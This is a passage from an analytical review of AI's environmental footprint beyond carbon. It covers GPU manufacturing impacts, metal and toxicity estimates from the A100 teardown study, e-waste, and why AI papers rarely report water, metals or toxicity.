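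Outsiders' estimates for one H100 are fairly close to NVIDIA's 164 kg. Clemm and Wimalawarne put it at about 200 kg, compared with 1,176 kg for a server without GPUs but with 4 terabytes of memory. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, calculated 225 kg with a simple model:

impact of a card = chip area × factor + memory size × factor + constant for all other parts

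The components agree much less closely than the totals. The model's estimates are 176 kg for memory and 16 kg for the GPU chip, while NVIDIA reports about 68 kg and 42 kg, so the errors partly cancel out. Part of the gap comes from comparing different cards. The 176 kg corresponds to 96 GB of memory under the model's factors, but the H100s on NVIDIA's board have 80 GB. With 80 GB, the model's total would be about 197 kg.

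Before these figures existed, researchers often assumed 150 kg per GPU, as Luccioni and colleagues did for BLOOM. Schneider and colleagues note that the original source of this number called it "arbitrary". It was close for the A100, for which Falk and colleagues calculated 128 kg up to the factory gate and 141 kg with delivery and disposal. It was too low for Google's chips, which come to 208 to 585 kg each without the host computer.

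### Taking the A100 apart

Falk and colleagues started with broken A100 cards from cloud providers. They separated a card into its casing, heatsink (the metal block that draws heat away), circuit board, power modules and main chip with its memory. They dissolved the packaging of the sealed components in hot sulphuric acid and measured the exposed chips with a caliper. They needed the area of silicon because databases give the impact of chip making per square centimetre.

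For the elemental analysis, a laboratory heated the parts to 500°C to remove plastics, then used three acid mixtures to dissolve what remained, since no single mixture dissolves every metal. It identified the elements from the light they emit in a hot plasma. The analysis excluded the casing because most of it would have burned away.

Making the card uses more material than the finished card contains, because chip makers etch away much of what they deposit. Falk and colleagues therefore added a loss for each element and assumed smaller losses for expensive ones. For 11 of 46 elements, they found no matching production process in their database, so they counted the depletion of the element but not the pollution from refining it.

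This work established what is in the card, but the team still relied on two commercial databases for the impacts of mining the copper or etching the silicon. They used Negaoctet for electronics and CODDE for general processes. Both databases' terms prohibit publishing the underlying data, so readers can check the list of parts but not the factors used to convert it into emissions.

Compared with relying on database values alone, the teardown raised the estimated carbon footprint by less than 2% but the estimated depletion of minerals and metals by 33%. For carbon, the choice of database matters more. Recalculating the main chip and memory with data from imec changed the climate impact by around 50%.

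### Impacts of making and using the card

The study's 16 categories come from the European Commission's method. Falk and colleagues applied them to two training runs, BLOOM in France and GPT-4 in Iowa. This table gives the stage with the largest share in six of the categories:

| Impact | BLOOM, France | GPT-4, Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Use, 87% | Use, 97% |
| Fossil resources | Use, 98% | Use, 96% |
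| Acidification | Use, 79% | Use, 90% |
| Excess nutrients on land | Use, 90% | Use, 97% |
| Minerals and metals | Manufacturing, 85% | Manufacturing, 71% |
| Human toxicity, cancer | Manufacturing, over 99% | Manufacturing, 94% |

The use phase has the largest share of the impact in 11 categories for BLOOM and 10 for GPT-4, and manufacturing has the largest in the rest. For BLOOM, manufacturing causes 83% of the ozone depletion and 57% of the non-cancer toxicity. Both cases use the same card, but manufacturing has a smaller share for GPT-4 because Iowa's electricity is dirtier. Even for metals, more than a quarter of GPT-4's impact comes from outside manufacturing, mainly from the electricity supply.

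In the first version of their abstract, Falk and colleagues attribute 96% of BLOOM's climate impact to the use phase. The later text gives 87%, which matches the study's totals of 38.9 tonnes for electricity and 5.8 tonnes for the cards.

"Use" in this study means only the electricity that the GPUs draw, so it excludes cooling and the rest of the server. The manufacturing figures also exclude the rest of the server. This omission matters for metals because *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an assessment of the speech model Moshi, found that although making GPUs and memory caused most of the embodied impact, power supplies were also important for resource depletion.

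The main chip and its memory account for 82% of the carbon emitted in making an A100 card, because chip factories use so much energy. The heatsink accounts for under 4% of the carbon but 80% of the metal depletion and 91% of the cancer toxicity. It is 98% copper, and mining and refining copper release toxic by-products. An assessment of the chip alone would miss most of the card's metal depletion and cancer toxicity.

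The main cause of such impacts for the A100 is a common industrial metal, whereas *From Cradle to Cloud* names "rare-metal supply chains" among the main causes.

To make the categories easier to compare, Falk and colleagues divided each result by one person's annual share of an estimated planetary limit. Training GPT-4 used up the annual climate budgets of about 11,500 people, the particulate budgets of 2,900, and the cancer toxicity and metal budgets of about 700 each. Training BLOOM, which ran on low-carbon French electricity, used up the fossil resource budgets of almost 200 people, the particulate budgets of almost 100 and the climate budgets of 53. Fossil resources ranked first because the method counts uranium as a fossil resource. These rankings depend on where researchers set each limit, and limits are much harder to establish for toxicity than for the climate.

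### Metals behind a training run

The elemental analysis also allows a simpler calculation, in kilograms of metal instead of impact scores. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, start from the number of calculations in a training run. For BLOOM, the allocation works like this:

1. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. With 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens, that makes 3.86 × 10²³.
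2. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion calculations a second, or 2.95 × 10²² in three years of continuous work.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 13.1 cards.
4. Real training reaches only 20% to 60% of a card's top speed, so the 13.1 has to be divided by the speed achieved.

At 20% and 50% of top speed, the paper's results are 66 and 27 cards. BLOOM's logged GPU-hours imply about 32%, which gives 41 cards, the same as the allocation by time described earlier. Multiplying by the contents of one card gives the metals. The last column applies the same step to the 5,029 cards that the paper calculates for GPT-4, at 35% of top speed and a lifetime of one year:

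| Element | One A100 | BLOOM, 41 cards | GPT-4, 5,029 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,374 g | 56 kg | 6,910 kg |
| Iron | 45.5 g | 1.9 kg | 229 kg |
| Nickel | 11.1 g | 0.46 kg | 56 kg |
| Chromium | 5.7 g | 0.23 kg | 28 kg |
| Lead | 0.66 g | 27 g | 3.3 kg |
| Gold | 0.043 g | 1.7 g | 0.21 kg |
| Cadmium | 0.0044 g | 0.18 g | 22 g |

According to the abstract of *From FLOPs to Footprints*, training GPT-4 involves extracting and eventually disposing of "up to 7 tons of toxic elements". Almost 99% of this is copper, which the paper classes as toxic because it is dangerous as dust, as vapour and in drinking water. The other ten elements it classes as toxic total about 94 kg. Weight is also a poor measure of harm, since a solid copper block in a server harms nobody and a gram of cadmium is far more dangerous than a gram of copper.

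The paper's highest estimate for GPT-4 is 8,800 cards, which would contain about 12 tonnes of these elements rather than 7. If the cards lasted three years and ran at 35% of top speed, the estimate would be 1,676 cards and 2.3 tonnes. The A100 assessment, by some of the same researchers, assumes a three-year lifetime and 57 million GPU-hours, which works out at about 2,170 cards. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so all these figures are based on leaks and guesses.

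The method also underestimates because it counts only what is in the finished card, leaving out the ore, the waste from refining and the rest of the data centre.

Others have begun to use this method. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on a family of Portuguese language models, attributes 307 g of copper, 10 g of iron and 4.5 g of tin to its ten training runs, or about 22% of one A100. The method takes little work for a developer who knows the training compute and the speed achieved, but so far it depends on the material composition of the A100 alone.

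### Metals in NVIDIA's sales and in Mistral's assessment

Morand and colleagues applied their model to NVIDIA's workstation cards released since 2013. The carbon footprint of making a card rose from around 50 kg to around 200 kg, largely because of the growth in memory. Metal depletion stayed at about 0.006 kg Sb eq per card, though they write in their discussion that both measures increased.

The model's estimate of metal depletion barely varies between cards, because nearly all of it comes from the constant for "all other parts", which is the same for every card. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* likewise notes that leaving the number and size of memory chips out of ADEME's calculator doesn't affect its metal results. In ADEME's own assessments of six cards, however, metal depletion ranged from 0.0025 to 0.0061 kg.

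Morand and colleagues cite the similarity between their results and ADEME's as support for their model. For the A100, the two metal figures differ by less than 0.1%, but this doesn't test the model, because the constant comes from ADEME's assessment of the same card. For the L4, a smaller card, the model's figure is more than twice ADEME's. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* also uses a constant for these parts, so its metal estimates for GPUs depend almost entirely on how many cards an AI model needed and for how long.

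The model is more useful for a rough total. For the AI cards that NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024, Morand and colleagues estimate 698,000 tonnes of CO2e (430,000 to 1,074,000) and 18.7 tonnes Sb eq (15.6 to 22.5). The ranges account for uncertainty about sales and differences between versions of a card, but not for errors in the model's factors.

Mistral made its 2025 assessment with ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. It estimated that training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, consumed 281,000 m³ of water and depleted 660 kg Sb eq of minerals and metals. It estimated that a 400-token response depletes 0.16 mg Sb eq.

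These metal figures are far higher than the A100 results imply. At 0.006 kg per card, 660 kg is the depletion from making about 109,000 A100s, or 3.5% of Morand and colleagues' total for a year of NVIDIA's sales. Spread over three years, the depletion from one A100 is 0.23 mg per hour, so a single response would account for 42 minutes of a card's life, though a response takes seconds on a machine that serves many users at once. Mistral counted more than graphics cards, and power supplies, memory and network equipment probably explain part of the gap. The gap is large enough to suggest that the studies also used different data or divided up the hardware differently, so their results shouldn't be compared directly.

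### Buildings and cooling systems

In Google's TPU study, Schneider and colleagues roughly estimated the emissions from data centre construction. They took a carbon footprint for construction, spread it over 20 years and divided it among the machines according to their electricity use. Construction accounts for 4% of the v5p chip's market-based lifetime emissions. The study has no figures for the land or the minerals in the concrete, steel and wiring, and it leaves out racks and network equipment. Lambert and Luccioni found that researchers rarely quantify the impact of new grid connections or of disposing of the infrastructure.

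Alissa and colleagues published Microsoft's life cycle assessment of cooling systems in *Nature* in 2025. It compares air cooling with cold plates, which carry liquid across the hottest chips, and with two kinds of immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a bath of fluid. Over the life of a data centre, the liquid systems reduced greenhouse gas emissions by 15% to 21%, energy demand by 15% to 20% and water consumption by 31% to 52%.

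These are modelled results for cloud data centres in general, so they don't show how much AI in particular would save. AI chips run hotter than most and often need liquid cooling, in which case air cooling is not a realistic baseline. The three metrics also leave out toxicity, which matters for immersion cooling because some of the fluids are PFAS, chemicals that barely break down in nature.

### Scrapped equipment

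*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* attributes AI's electronic waste to the rapid succession of GPU generations and the large number of machines, but it rates the "e-waste intensity" of different kinds of AI only as low, moderate or high. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Computational Science*, Wang, Zhang, Tzachor and Chen estimated that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of e-waste between 2020 and 2030, depending on how fast its use grows. They also estimated that reusing hardware and keeping it in service longer could reduce this by 16% to 86%.

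The projection assumes that servers last three years, and some evidence supports short lifetimes. *From FLOPs to Footprints* cites a study of 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs in which failures clustered around 2.8 years, and an anonymous Google engineer who put the limit for heavily used GPUs at three years. Google's own TPU study, however, assumes six years. Operators may also repair failed cards and return them to service, or scrap working cards because newer ones are cheaper to run.

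When sales are growing, the assumed lifetime of equipment strongly affects how much becomes scrap in a given year. According to sales estimates in Morand and colleagues, NVIDIA sold about 200,000 AI cards in the first quarter of 2022 and more than a million in the first quarter of 2025. If cards last three years, those sold in early 2025 will become scrap in early 2028, adding about 1,500 tonnes of waste at the A100's weight of 1.5 kg. If cards last six years, those sold in early 2022 will become scrap that quarter instead, adding about 300 tonnes. Both figures are very small compared with the projected millions of tonnes, most of which must come from the rest of the servers.

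Falk and colleagues used data from Ecosystem, a French recycling organisation, to model disposal in both France and Iowa. For a card running on French electricity, disposal caused at least 35% of the freshwater ecotoxicity and 18% of the land use, but only about 1.5% of the emissions from making, delivering and scrapping the card. The real toxicity is probably higher, because the data cover only legal disposal and omit informal recyclers, who may burn cables or strip boards with acid. The team also left out the water used in disposal because of an error in the database.

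*From Cradle to Cloud* overstates what is known about disposal. It says that disposal causes only a small part of AI hardware's climate impact but can be "much more significant" for metal depletion, human toxicity and ecotoxicity, and cites the TPU study and the A100 study. The TPU study can't support the claim about metal depletion and toxicity, because it measures only greenhouse gases. It describes how Google could recover copper, gold and other metals from old machines, but only to estimate the carbon this might save, which is up to 4% of embodied emissions. The study leaves that saving out of its totals.

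The A100 study supports the claim for ecotoxicity, at least on French electricity. In the same study, manufacturing accounts for 85% of BLOOM's total metal depletion and more than 99% of its total cancer toxicity.

### Confidential data, old factories and toxicity factors

Companies keep the best manufacturing data secret. Schneider and colleagues used exact chip sizes and factory yields in their calculations but did not publish them for the newer TPUs. They argue that releasing only the resulting emissions lets a company be open without exposing its designs. This is a fair compromise that more companies could adopt, but nobody outside Google can check the results. Falk and colleagues had the same difficulty with NVIDIA's carbon summary, which lacks the detail needed to reproduce its figures.

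The available open data are old. Morand and colleagues base their factor for GPU chips on Intel processors made in Ireland in 2016 and 2017 with a 14-nanometre process. The A100 uses a 7-nanometre process and the H100 a 5-nanometre one, and finer circuits generally take more energy to make per square centimetre. For memory, their model uses an average density from 2015 to 2021. Newer memory fits more data into the same area, so the model probably assigns too much silicon to recent cards. The old data would explain why the model's H100 figures are lower than NVIDIA's for the chip and higher for memory.

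Morand and colleagues left out toxicity and water because they lacked recent open data. Even the A100 study had no good data for the power modules, which are complex parts containing several chips and aren't covered by the databases. Falk and colleagues describe their figures for manufacturing these modules as a low-quality lower bound.

The toxicity factors add much more uncertainty. When USEtox's developers introduced the model in 2008, they estimated that its factors were accurate to within a factor of 100 to 1,000 for human health and 10 to 100 for freshwater ecotoxicity. Metals cause most of the A100's toxicity, and the developers labelled the factors for metals as interim, meaning that they are less reliable than most of the others.

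An error that affects every stage equally would change the total but not each stage's share. The shares would also change if the toxicity factors were too high for pollutants from copper mining but correct for those from power stations. For GPT-4, manufacturing has 17 times the cancer toxicity of use, so the two would be equal if manufacturing's toxicity were overestimated 17-fold relative to that of use, which is well within the uncertainty of the factors. The result for BLOOM is more secure because the ratio is about 250.

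A toxicity score also can't show who is affected. Falk and colleagues note that the same score could mean severe harm to one person or slight harm to a million. The databases mostly ignore where a release happens, but the people at risk live near particular mines, smelters, chip factories and scrapyards. Measuring the harm would require knowing which sites supplied the material for a given card and what they released, and none of these assessments traces a card's materials back to individual sites.

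## Why papers report energy and carbon and seldom anything else

Researchers have proposed at least six reasons why AI papers concentrate on energy and carbon: the availability of power sensors, the ease of converting energy to carbon, confidential company data, the design of forms and laws, money, and the local nature of burdens such as water use. These explanations are mostly untested, and nobody has tested them against each other. A few surveys and interviews have looked at why people don't report energy or carbon, but none was designed to find out why those who do report them leave out everything else. The best available check is whether each explanation fits what papers report.

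### What researchers and companies say

The first explanation was that reporting is too complicated. According to *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022), Henderson and colleagues hypothesised in 2020 that the difficulty of collecting energy and carbon data was one of the main obstacles to reporting.

Later surveys give this some support. *FAIR+S* (Valko, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who work with research data and software, 27 of whom met its criteria for experts. The experts named obstacles including a lack of time, tools and expertise, and journals and funders that don't reward the effort. On shared computing clusters, researchers often can't see how much energy their work uses. Respondents found it easier to report the type of processor than its energy use. The survey was small and recruited partly through green software groups, whose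 members are probably keener on reporting than most researchers.

Researchers in a neighbouring field, fluid flow simulation, knew even less. None of those interviewed for *Community attitudes towards the environmental cost of computational fluid dynamics research* (2025) could estimate the carbon footprint of their work or name a tool for calculating it.

*Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (De Martino, Lambiase and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 machine learning practitioners. The most common obstacles were a lack of government incentives (36%), methods (35%), motivation (33%), software frameworks (32%) and metrics (31%). Respondents chose from a list based on eight earlier interviews. The survey defined sustainability to include fairness and cost, so the answers relate only loosely to environmental reporting.

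Companies that use AI gave even less explanation. Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?*, interviewed 11 people from ten organisations in the Netherlands. One said their company monitored the carbon footprint of its AI. The other ten did no such monitoring and gave no clear reason. Only one of the 11 raised water use as a concern.

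### Sensors

Power sensors are probably not the main reason that papers focus on energy. A GPU has a sensor for its power draw, while nothing in a server records the copper mined for it or the chemicals released in making it. But many published energy figures are running time multiplied by rated power, which requires no sensor. The audits of ordinary papers also found energy figures in at most 1% of them, even though sensors are standard on the GPUs that most researchers use.

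In a survey by De Martino and colleagues, 34% of practitioners said they had used the energy tracker CodeCarbon, and 13% had used Intel's power readings. The respondents did not write the audited papers, and they may have overstated what they do. Still, the gap between the survey and the audit suggests that some people measure energy and never publish the result.

No sensors track metals or toxic releases during a training run, so nobody meters them. But most carbon figures are estimates, so the lack of sensors doesn't explain why so few papers estimate metals or toxic releases too.

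### Conversion from energy

Multiplying energy use by a conversion factor gives carbon emissions, and the same method gives the water consumed at power stations and the land used to generate the electricity. Yet papers report water far less often than carbon, and land hardly ever, so ease of conversion alone does not explain why they report carbon. The review by Verdecchia and colleagues showed that papers once reported carbon much less often than energy.

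Papers probably report carbon more often than other metrics because it is easier to calculate. Trackers such as CodeCarbon do it automatically, and *From Cradle to Cloud* takes their success as a sign that accessible tools encourage researchers to report energy. This is plausible, but the review doesn't compare reporting before and after such a tool became available.

Choosing a conversion factor for water is also harder. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, applied the range of methods found in published studies to a single US case and got results that differed about 24-fold. Some of the difficulty arises because water use depends on cooling design. For example, a data centre that cools its chips with liquid at 45°C can use dry coolers, which evaporate no water, as long as the outside air is below about 40°C.

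### Data held by companies

Chip makers know which materials and chemicals their factories use, and data centre operators know how much water they buy. Outsiders have to take hardware apart or rely on old databases. According to Masanet, many large operators don't disclose water use for individual data centres. Masanet also cites an estimate that ordinary businesses run around 13,000 midsize data centres in the United States, many of which may never disclose their water use.

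Confidentiality explains why outsiders' figures for metals and toxicity are few and rough, but not why the companies that have the data report so narrowly. Google's and NVIDIA's hardware assessments are much narrower than the one Falk and colleagues made from broken cards.

### Forms

Authors often know more than they publish. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers on large general-purpose models:

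| | Papers for which authors gave the figure in the survey | Of these, papers that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 116 |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 151 |
| GPU-hours | 281 | 32 |

The last column is calculated from the study's missing rates of 59.7%, 48.3% and 88.6%. The study says in one place that 249 papers reported GPU-hours, but its missing rate shows that 249 papers did not report them.

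Some authors may have answered from memory, so their figures may be inaccurate. But lack of knowledge can't be the main reason so few papers give GPU-hours. Hao and colleagues found that conferences that enforce questions about computing tend to have higher reporting rates, though they compared only eight conferences, which also differ in subject.

Hugging Face's model pages are stronger evidence that forms affect which metric people report. The pages have a standard field for emissions, and far more of them give emissions than electricity use. Conference forms, including CVPR's, have questions about computing but none about water or metals.

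### EU law and technical standards

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose AI models must keep, including the computing used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Developers who don't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. The annex doesn't mention carbon, water or materials.

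Developers have to show this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce it from August 2026.

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a form based on the annex. Signatories report the energy used for training in megawatt-hours and explain how they determined it. For inference, they report the amount of computation used in a benchmark, not the energy. Neither document would lead companies to report water use, and readers of research papers may never see the energy figures.

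Other parts of the Act are broader but weaker. Article 95 provides for voluntary codes of conduct on assessing and reducing AI's environmental impact. In 2024, before the Act came into force, Sampatsing and colleagues interviewed 11 people, ten of whom said it had not affected how their companies used AI.

Under a 2024 EU regulation, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report their energy use, total water input and drinking water input every year. The EU publishes only aggregated results, so a researcher can't look up the figures for the data centre that trained a particular model. Total water input includes water that the facility later discharges, so the EU's water usage effectiveness (WUE) indicator, which divides total water input by computing energy, can overstate how much water a data centre consumes.

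Technical standards vary more:

| Rule or standard | Applies to | Energy or carbon | Other burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | A model | Energy | None |
| Code of practice | A model | Training energy | None |
| EU data centre reporting | A data centre | Energy | Water input |
| ISO/IEC 21031 | Software | Carbon, including hardware | None |
| ISO 14040 and 14044 | Any product | Both possible | Any LCA category |
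| AFNOR Spec 2314 | AI services | Both | Several LCA categories |

ISO/IEC 21031 defines a carbon score per unit of software use. *From Cradle to Cloud* points out that ISO/IEC 5338, a standard on the AI life cycle, doesn't specify which environmental metrics to declare at each stage. A 2025 ISO technical report, ISO/IEC TR 20226, discusses pollution and waste from AI but sets no requirements.

The broadest framework is the 2024 one for "frugal AI" from AFNOR, the French standards body, which is based on life cycle assessment. Mistral followed it for its 2025 study, which included metal depletion. Mistral may have chosen the framework because it already wanted a broad assessment, so this one case can't show that the framework caused the broader reporting.

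### Money and secrecy

Electricity costs money, so developers have a reason to track it even if they don't care about the environment. In a survey by De Martino and colleagues, two thirds of practitioners said their teams optimised processor use to reduce energy consumption. The companies in the Dutch interviews adopted AI mainly for efficiency, and four interviewees tracked tokens, the usual basis for billing. One said the company could convert its spending into a CO2 figure but didn't.

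The price of a GPU already includes the cost of its metals, so a buyer saves nothing by knowing how much copper went into it. Cost therefore explains why developers measure energy but not other environmental burdens. It explains less well why they measure carbon, which most developers don't pay for directly.

Companies have reasons to keep their measurements secret. An energy figure can help competitors work out how much computing a model needed, and a carbon intensity can reveal where it was trained. *From Cradle to Cloud* reports that some papers use the average US carbon intensity to avoid disclosing a data centre's location. Luccioni and colleagues add that inflated outside estimates damage developers' reputations and may make them even less willing to disclose. But secrecy should suppress energy figures at least as much as figures on metals, so it can't explain why papers report metals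 less often.

### Local burdens and established habits

The harm from consuming a litre of water or releasing a gram of cadmium depends on where it happens, unlike the effect of emitting a tonne of CO2. Global totals for water use and toxicity therefore mean little, which makes both harder to report well than carbon.

Metal depletion has a single global unit, as carbon does, so the lack of such a unit doesn't explain why figures for it are missing. The more likely reason is that estimating it requires a list of the materials in the equipment.

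Habit may also matter. According to Luna Carmeno and colleagues, studies of AI and the environment have come mainly from engineering and computer science. Researchers in these fields work with electricity and computing more than with minerals or water. Research on data centre energy also began earlier, with the first major studies appearing in 2007 and 2008, while the first account of a data centre "water footprint" dates from 2015.

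This is changing for water. Masanet found 31 large-scale studies of data centre water use published since 2015, 90% of them since 2023. English-language news stories that mention data centres and water rose from about 8,000 in 2021 to more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026, and US legislators and officials have introduced more than 120 related policies since January 2025. Public concern can evidently lead researchers to study an impact that is local and hard to measure, but there has been no comparable surge for metals and toxicity.

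### Energy and carbon as stand-ins for other burdens

The best defence of narrow reporting is that energy or carbon tracks most other environmental burdens, so one good figure could replace many poor ones. Life cycle research outside AI partly supports this. Huijbregts, Rombouts and colleagues (2006) tested the idea in *Is Cumulative Fossil Energy Demand a Useful Indicator for the Environmental Performance of Products?* They compared the fossil energy used over the life of 1,218 products in energy, materials, transport and waste treatment with the products' other impacts. Outside waste treatment, fossil energy demand explained 46% to 100% of the variation in most impact categories, including global warming, acidification and human toxicity.

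A 2010 follow-up by Huijbregts and colleagues compared the energy demand of 498 commodities, such as metals, plastics and chemicals, with the results of six broader assessment methods. Fossil energy use was the most important cause of environmental damage for most of the commodities under all six methods. Agricultural products were the main exception.

The 2006 study also found that estimates of a single product's impact based on its fossil energy demand were uncertain by more than a factor of ten in most categories. Fossil energy demand can therefore help to rank very different products, but it is little use for choosing between two similar GPUs. *Ecological footprint accounting in the life cycle assessment of products* (Huijbregts, Hellweg and Frischknecht, 2008) reports that it is an even weaker guide to land use.

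*Limitations of Carbon Footprint as Indicator of Environmental Sustainability* (Laurent, Olsen and Hauschild, 2012) is the main evidence against using carbon as a stand-in for other environmental impacts. The study compared the carbon footprints of about 4,000 products, technologies and services with 13 other impact scores. Some impacts, especially those from toxic substances, often did not rise and fall with carbon. A company that cut only its carbon footprint could therefore increase other kinds of damage without noticing.

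Both findings apply to AI hardware, but to different stages. Running a GPU causes harm mainly through electricity generation, where burning fossil fuels emits carbon and also causes acidification and several other impacts. Making a GPU is closer to the cases in which carbon is a poor guide to other impacts. In the A100 study, the copper heatsink caused most of the metal depletion but very little of the manufacturing carbon. Averages for all products can hide this kind of difference. *Applying cumulative exergy demand (CExD) indicators to the ecoinvent database* measures resource use by the useful energy that resources contain. It reports that minerals and metal ores made up 4% of the total on average but 38% for metallic products.

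The A100 results also allow a rough test of carbon as a stand-in. Dividing the figures for GPT-4, trained in Iowa, by those for BLOOM, trained in France, gives these ratios:

| Measure | GPT-4 relative to BLOOM |
|---|---|
| GPU-hours and GPU electricity | 53 times |
| Climate change | About 220 times |
| Metal depletion | About 63 times |
| Human toxicity, cancer | About 56 times |

The ratios for metals and toxicity are derived from GPU-hours and manufacturing's share of each impact. Scaling up BLOOM's impacts by the ratio of the two models' carbon emissions would overestimate GPT-4's metal depletion by a factor of about 3.5 and its cancer toxicity by a factor of about four. Most of the error arises because the Iowa electricity used for GPT-4 emits far more carbon per kWh than the French electricity used for BLOOM.

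Electricity use looks like a much better guide in this table largely because Falk and colleagues assumed the same card, power draw and three-year lifetime for both models, so electricity and hardware could only rise together. If one operator kept its cards for six years, the metal depletion from manufacturing per GPU-hour would halve, while the electricity used per GPU-hour would stay the same.

The favourable studies from 2006 and 2010 also measured energy demand over a product's whole life, including mining and manufacturing, whereas AI papers usually report only the electricity used to run the hardware. A kilowatt-hour counts the same in these papers whether it comes from a nuclear or a coal plant, although the fossil energy demand is very different.

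Evidence from data centres gives even less support for using carbon as a proxy for water use and air pollution. Li and colleagues and Han and colleagues found that carbon correlates only weakly with them. Carbon is therefore a reasonable guide to some impacts of burning fuel but a poor one to metals, toxicity and water.

### The objection of false precision

Another defence of narrow reporting is that extra metrics would look more precise than they are. A toxicity score given to two decimal places next to a metered energy figure might seem equally reliable, even though the factors used to calculate it could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

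Carbon figures are imprecise too. Elsworth and colleagues note that published estimates for similar AI tasks differ by a factor of ten because studies include different things. The Amazon paper *Amortizing AI training carbon footprint* points out that there is no consensus on what counts as training emissions. It puts the final training run's share of a project's emissions at 4% for the speech model Moshi, 37% for BLOOM and 50% for OLMo, though the OLMo team's own figures suggest about two thirds. A paper that reports only the final run could therefore leave out between a third and nearly all of a project's emissions.

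This reply is only partly convincing. Stating clearly what a carbon figure includes removes much of the disagreement about it, but openness by an AI developer can't make toxicity factors more accurate. A better answer is to report uncertain figures as ranges, with their assumptions. Valko and colleagues include this in their proposed principles for carbon data, and it would suit toxicity even better. Leaving a burden out can also mislead readers, who may take the missing figure to mean that the burden is small.

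### Whether footprints inform decisions

In *Beyond Counting Carbon*, Cook, Jacob and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for assessing AI's net carbon impact, meaning the emissions it causes minus those it helps avoid. They recalculated a published case study using principles that most established frameworks share, and the result changed considerably. They conclude that today's frameworks aren't accurate enough to inform decisions about AI's environmental impact, particularly because they handle indirect effects poorly.

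If this criticism is right, adding water and metals to a carbon footprint won't show whether an AI system is good for the environment overall. That depends on what people would have done without the system, which no meter or materials list can show. But the criticism applies less to narrower decisions. An operator choosing between two sites for the same job can ignore the benefits, because they are the same at both, and a second metric can change the choice. In the simulation by Han and colleagues, shifting work between data centres to minimise carbon raised health costs, while minimising health costs led to a different allocation.

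It also isn't clear whether people act on footprint figures. Lenoir and Parker (2025) attribute awareness of AI's environmental impact largely to experts who published numbers, but awareness doesn't necessarily change what researchers do. *Does measuring carbon change behaviour?* (Bremer, van der Scheer and Lannelongue, 2026) describes a randomised trial in at least six research organisations that will test whether a dashboard showing the carbon footprint of researchers' computing changes their behaviour, and whether any change lasts. The trial won't show whether figures for water, metals or toxicity would have the same effect.
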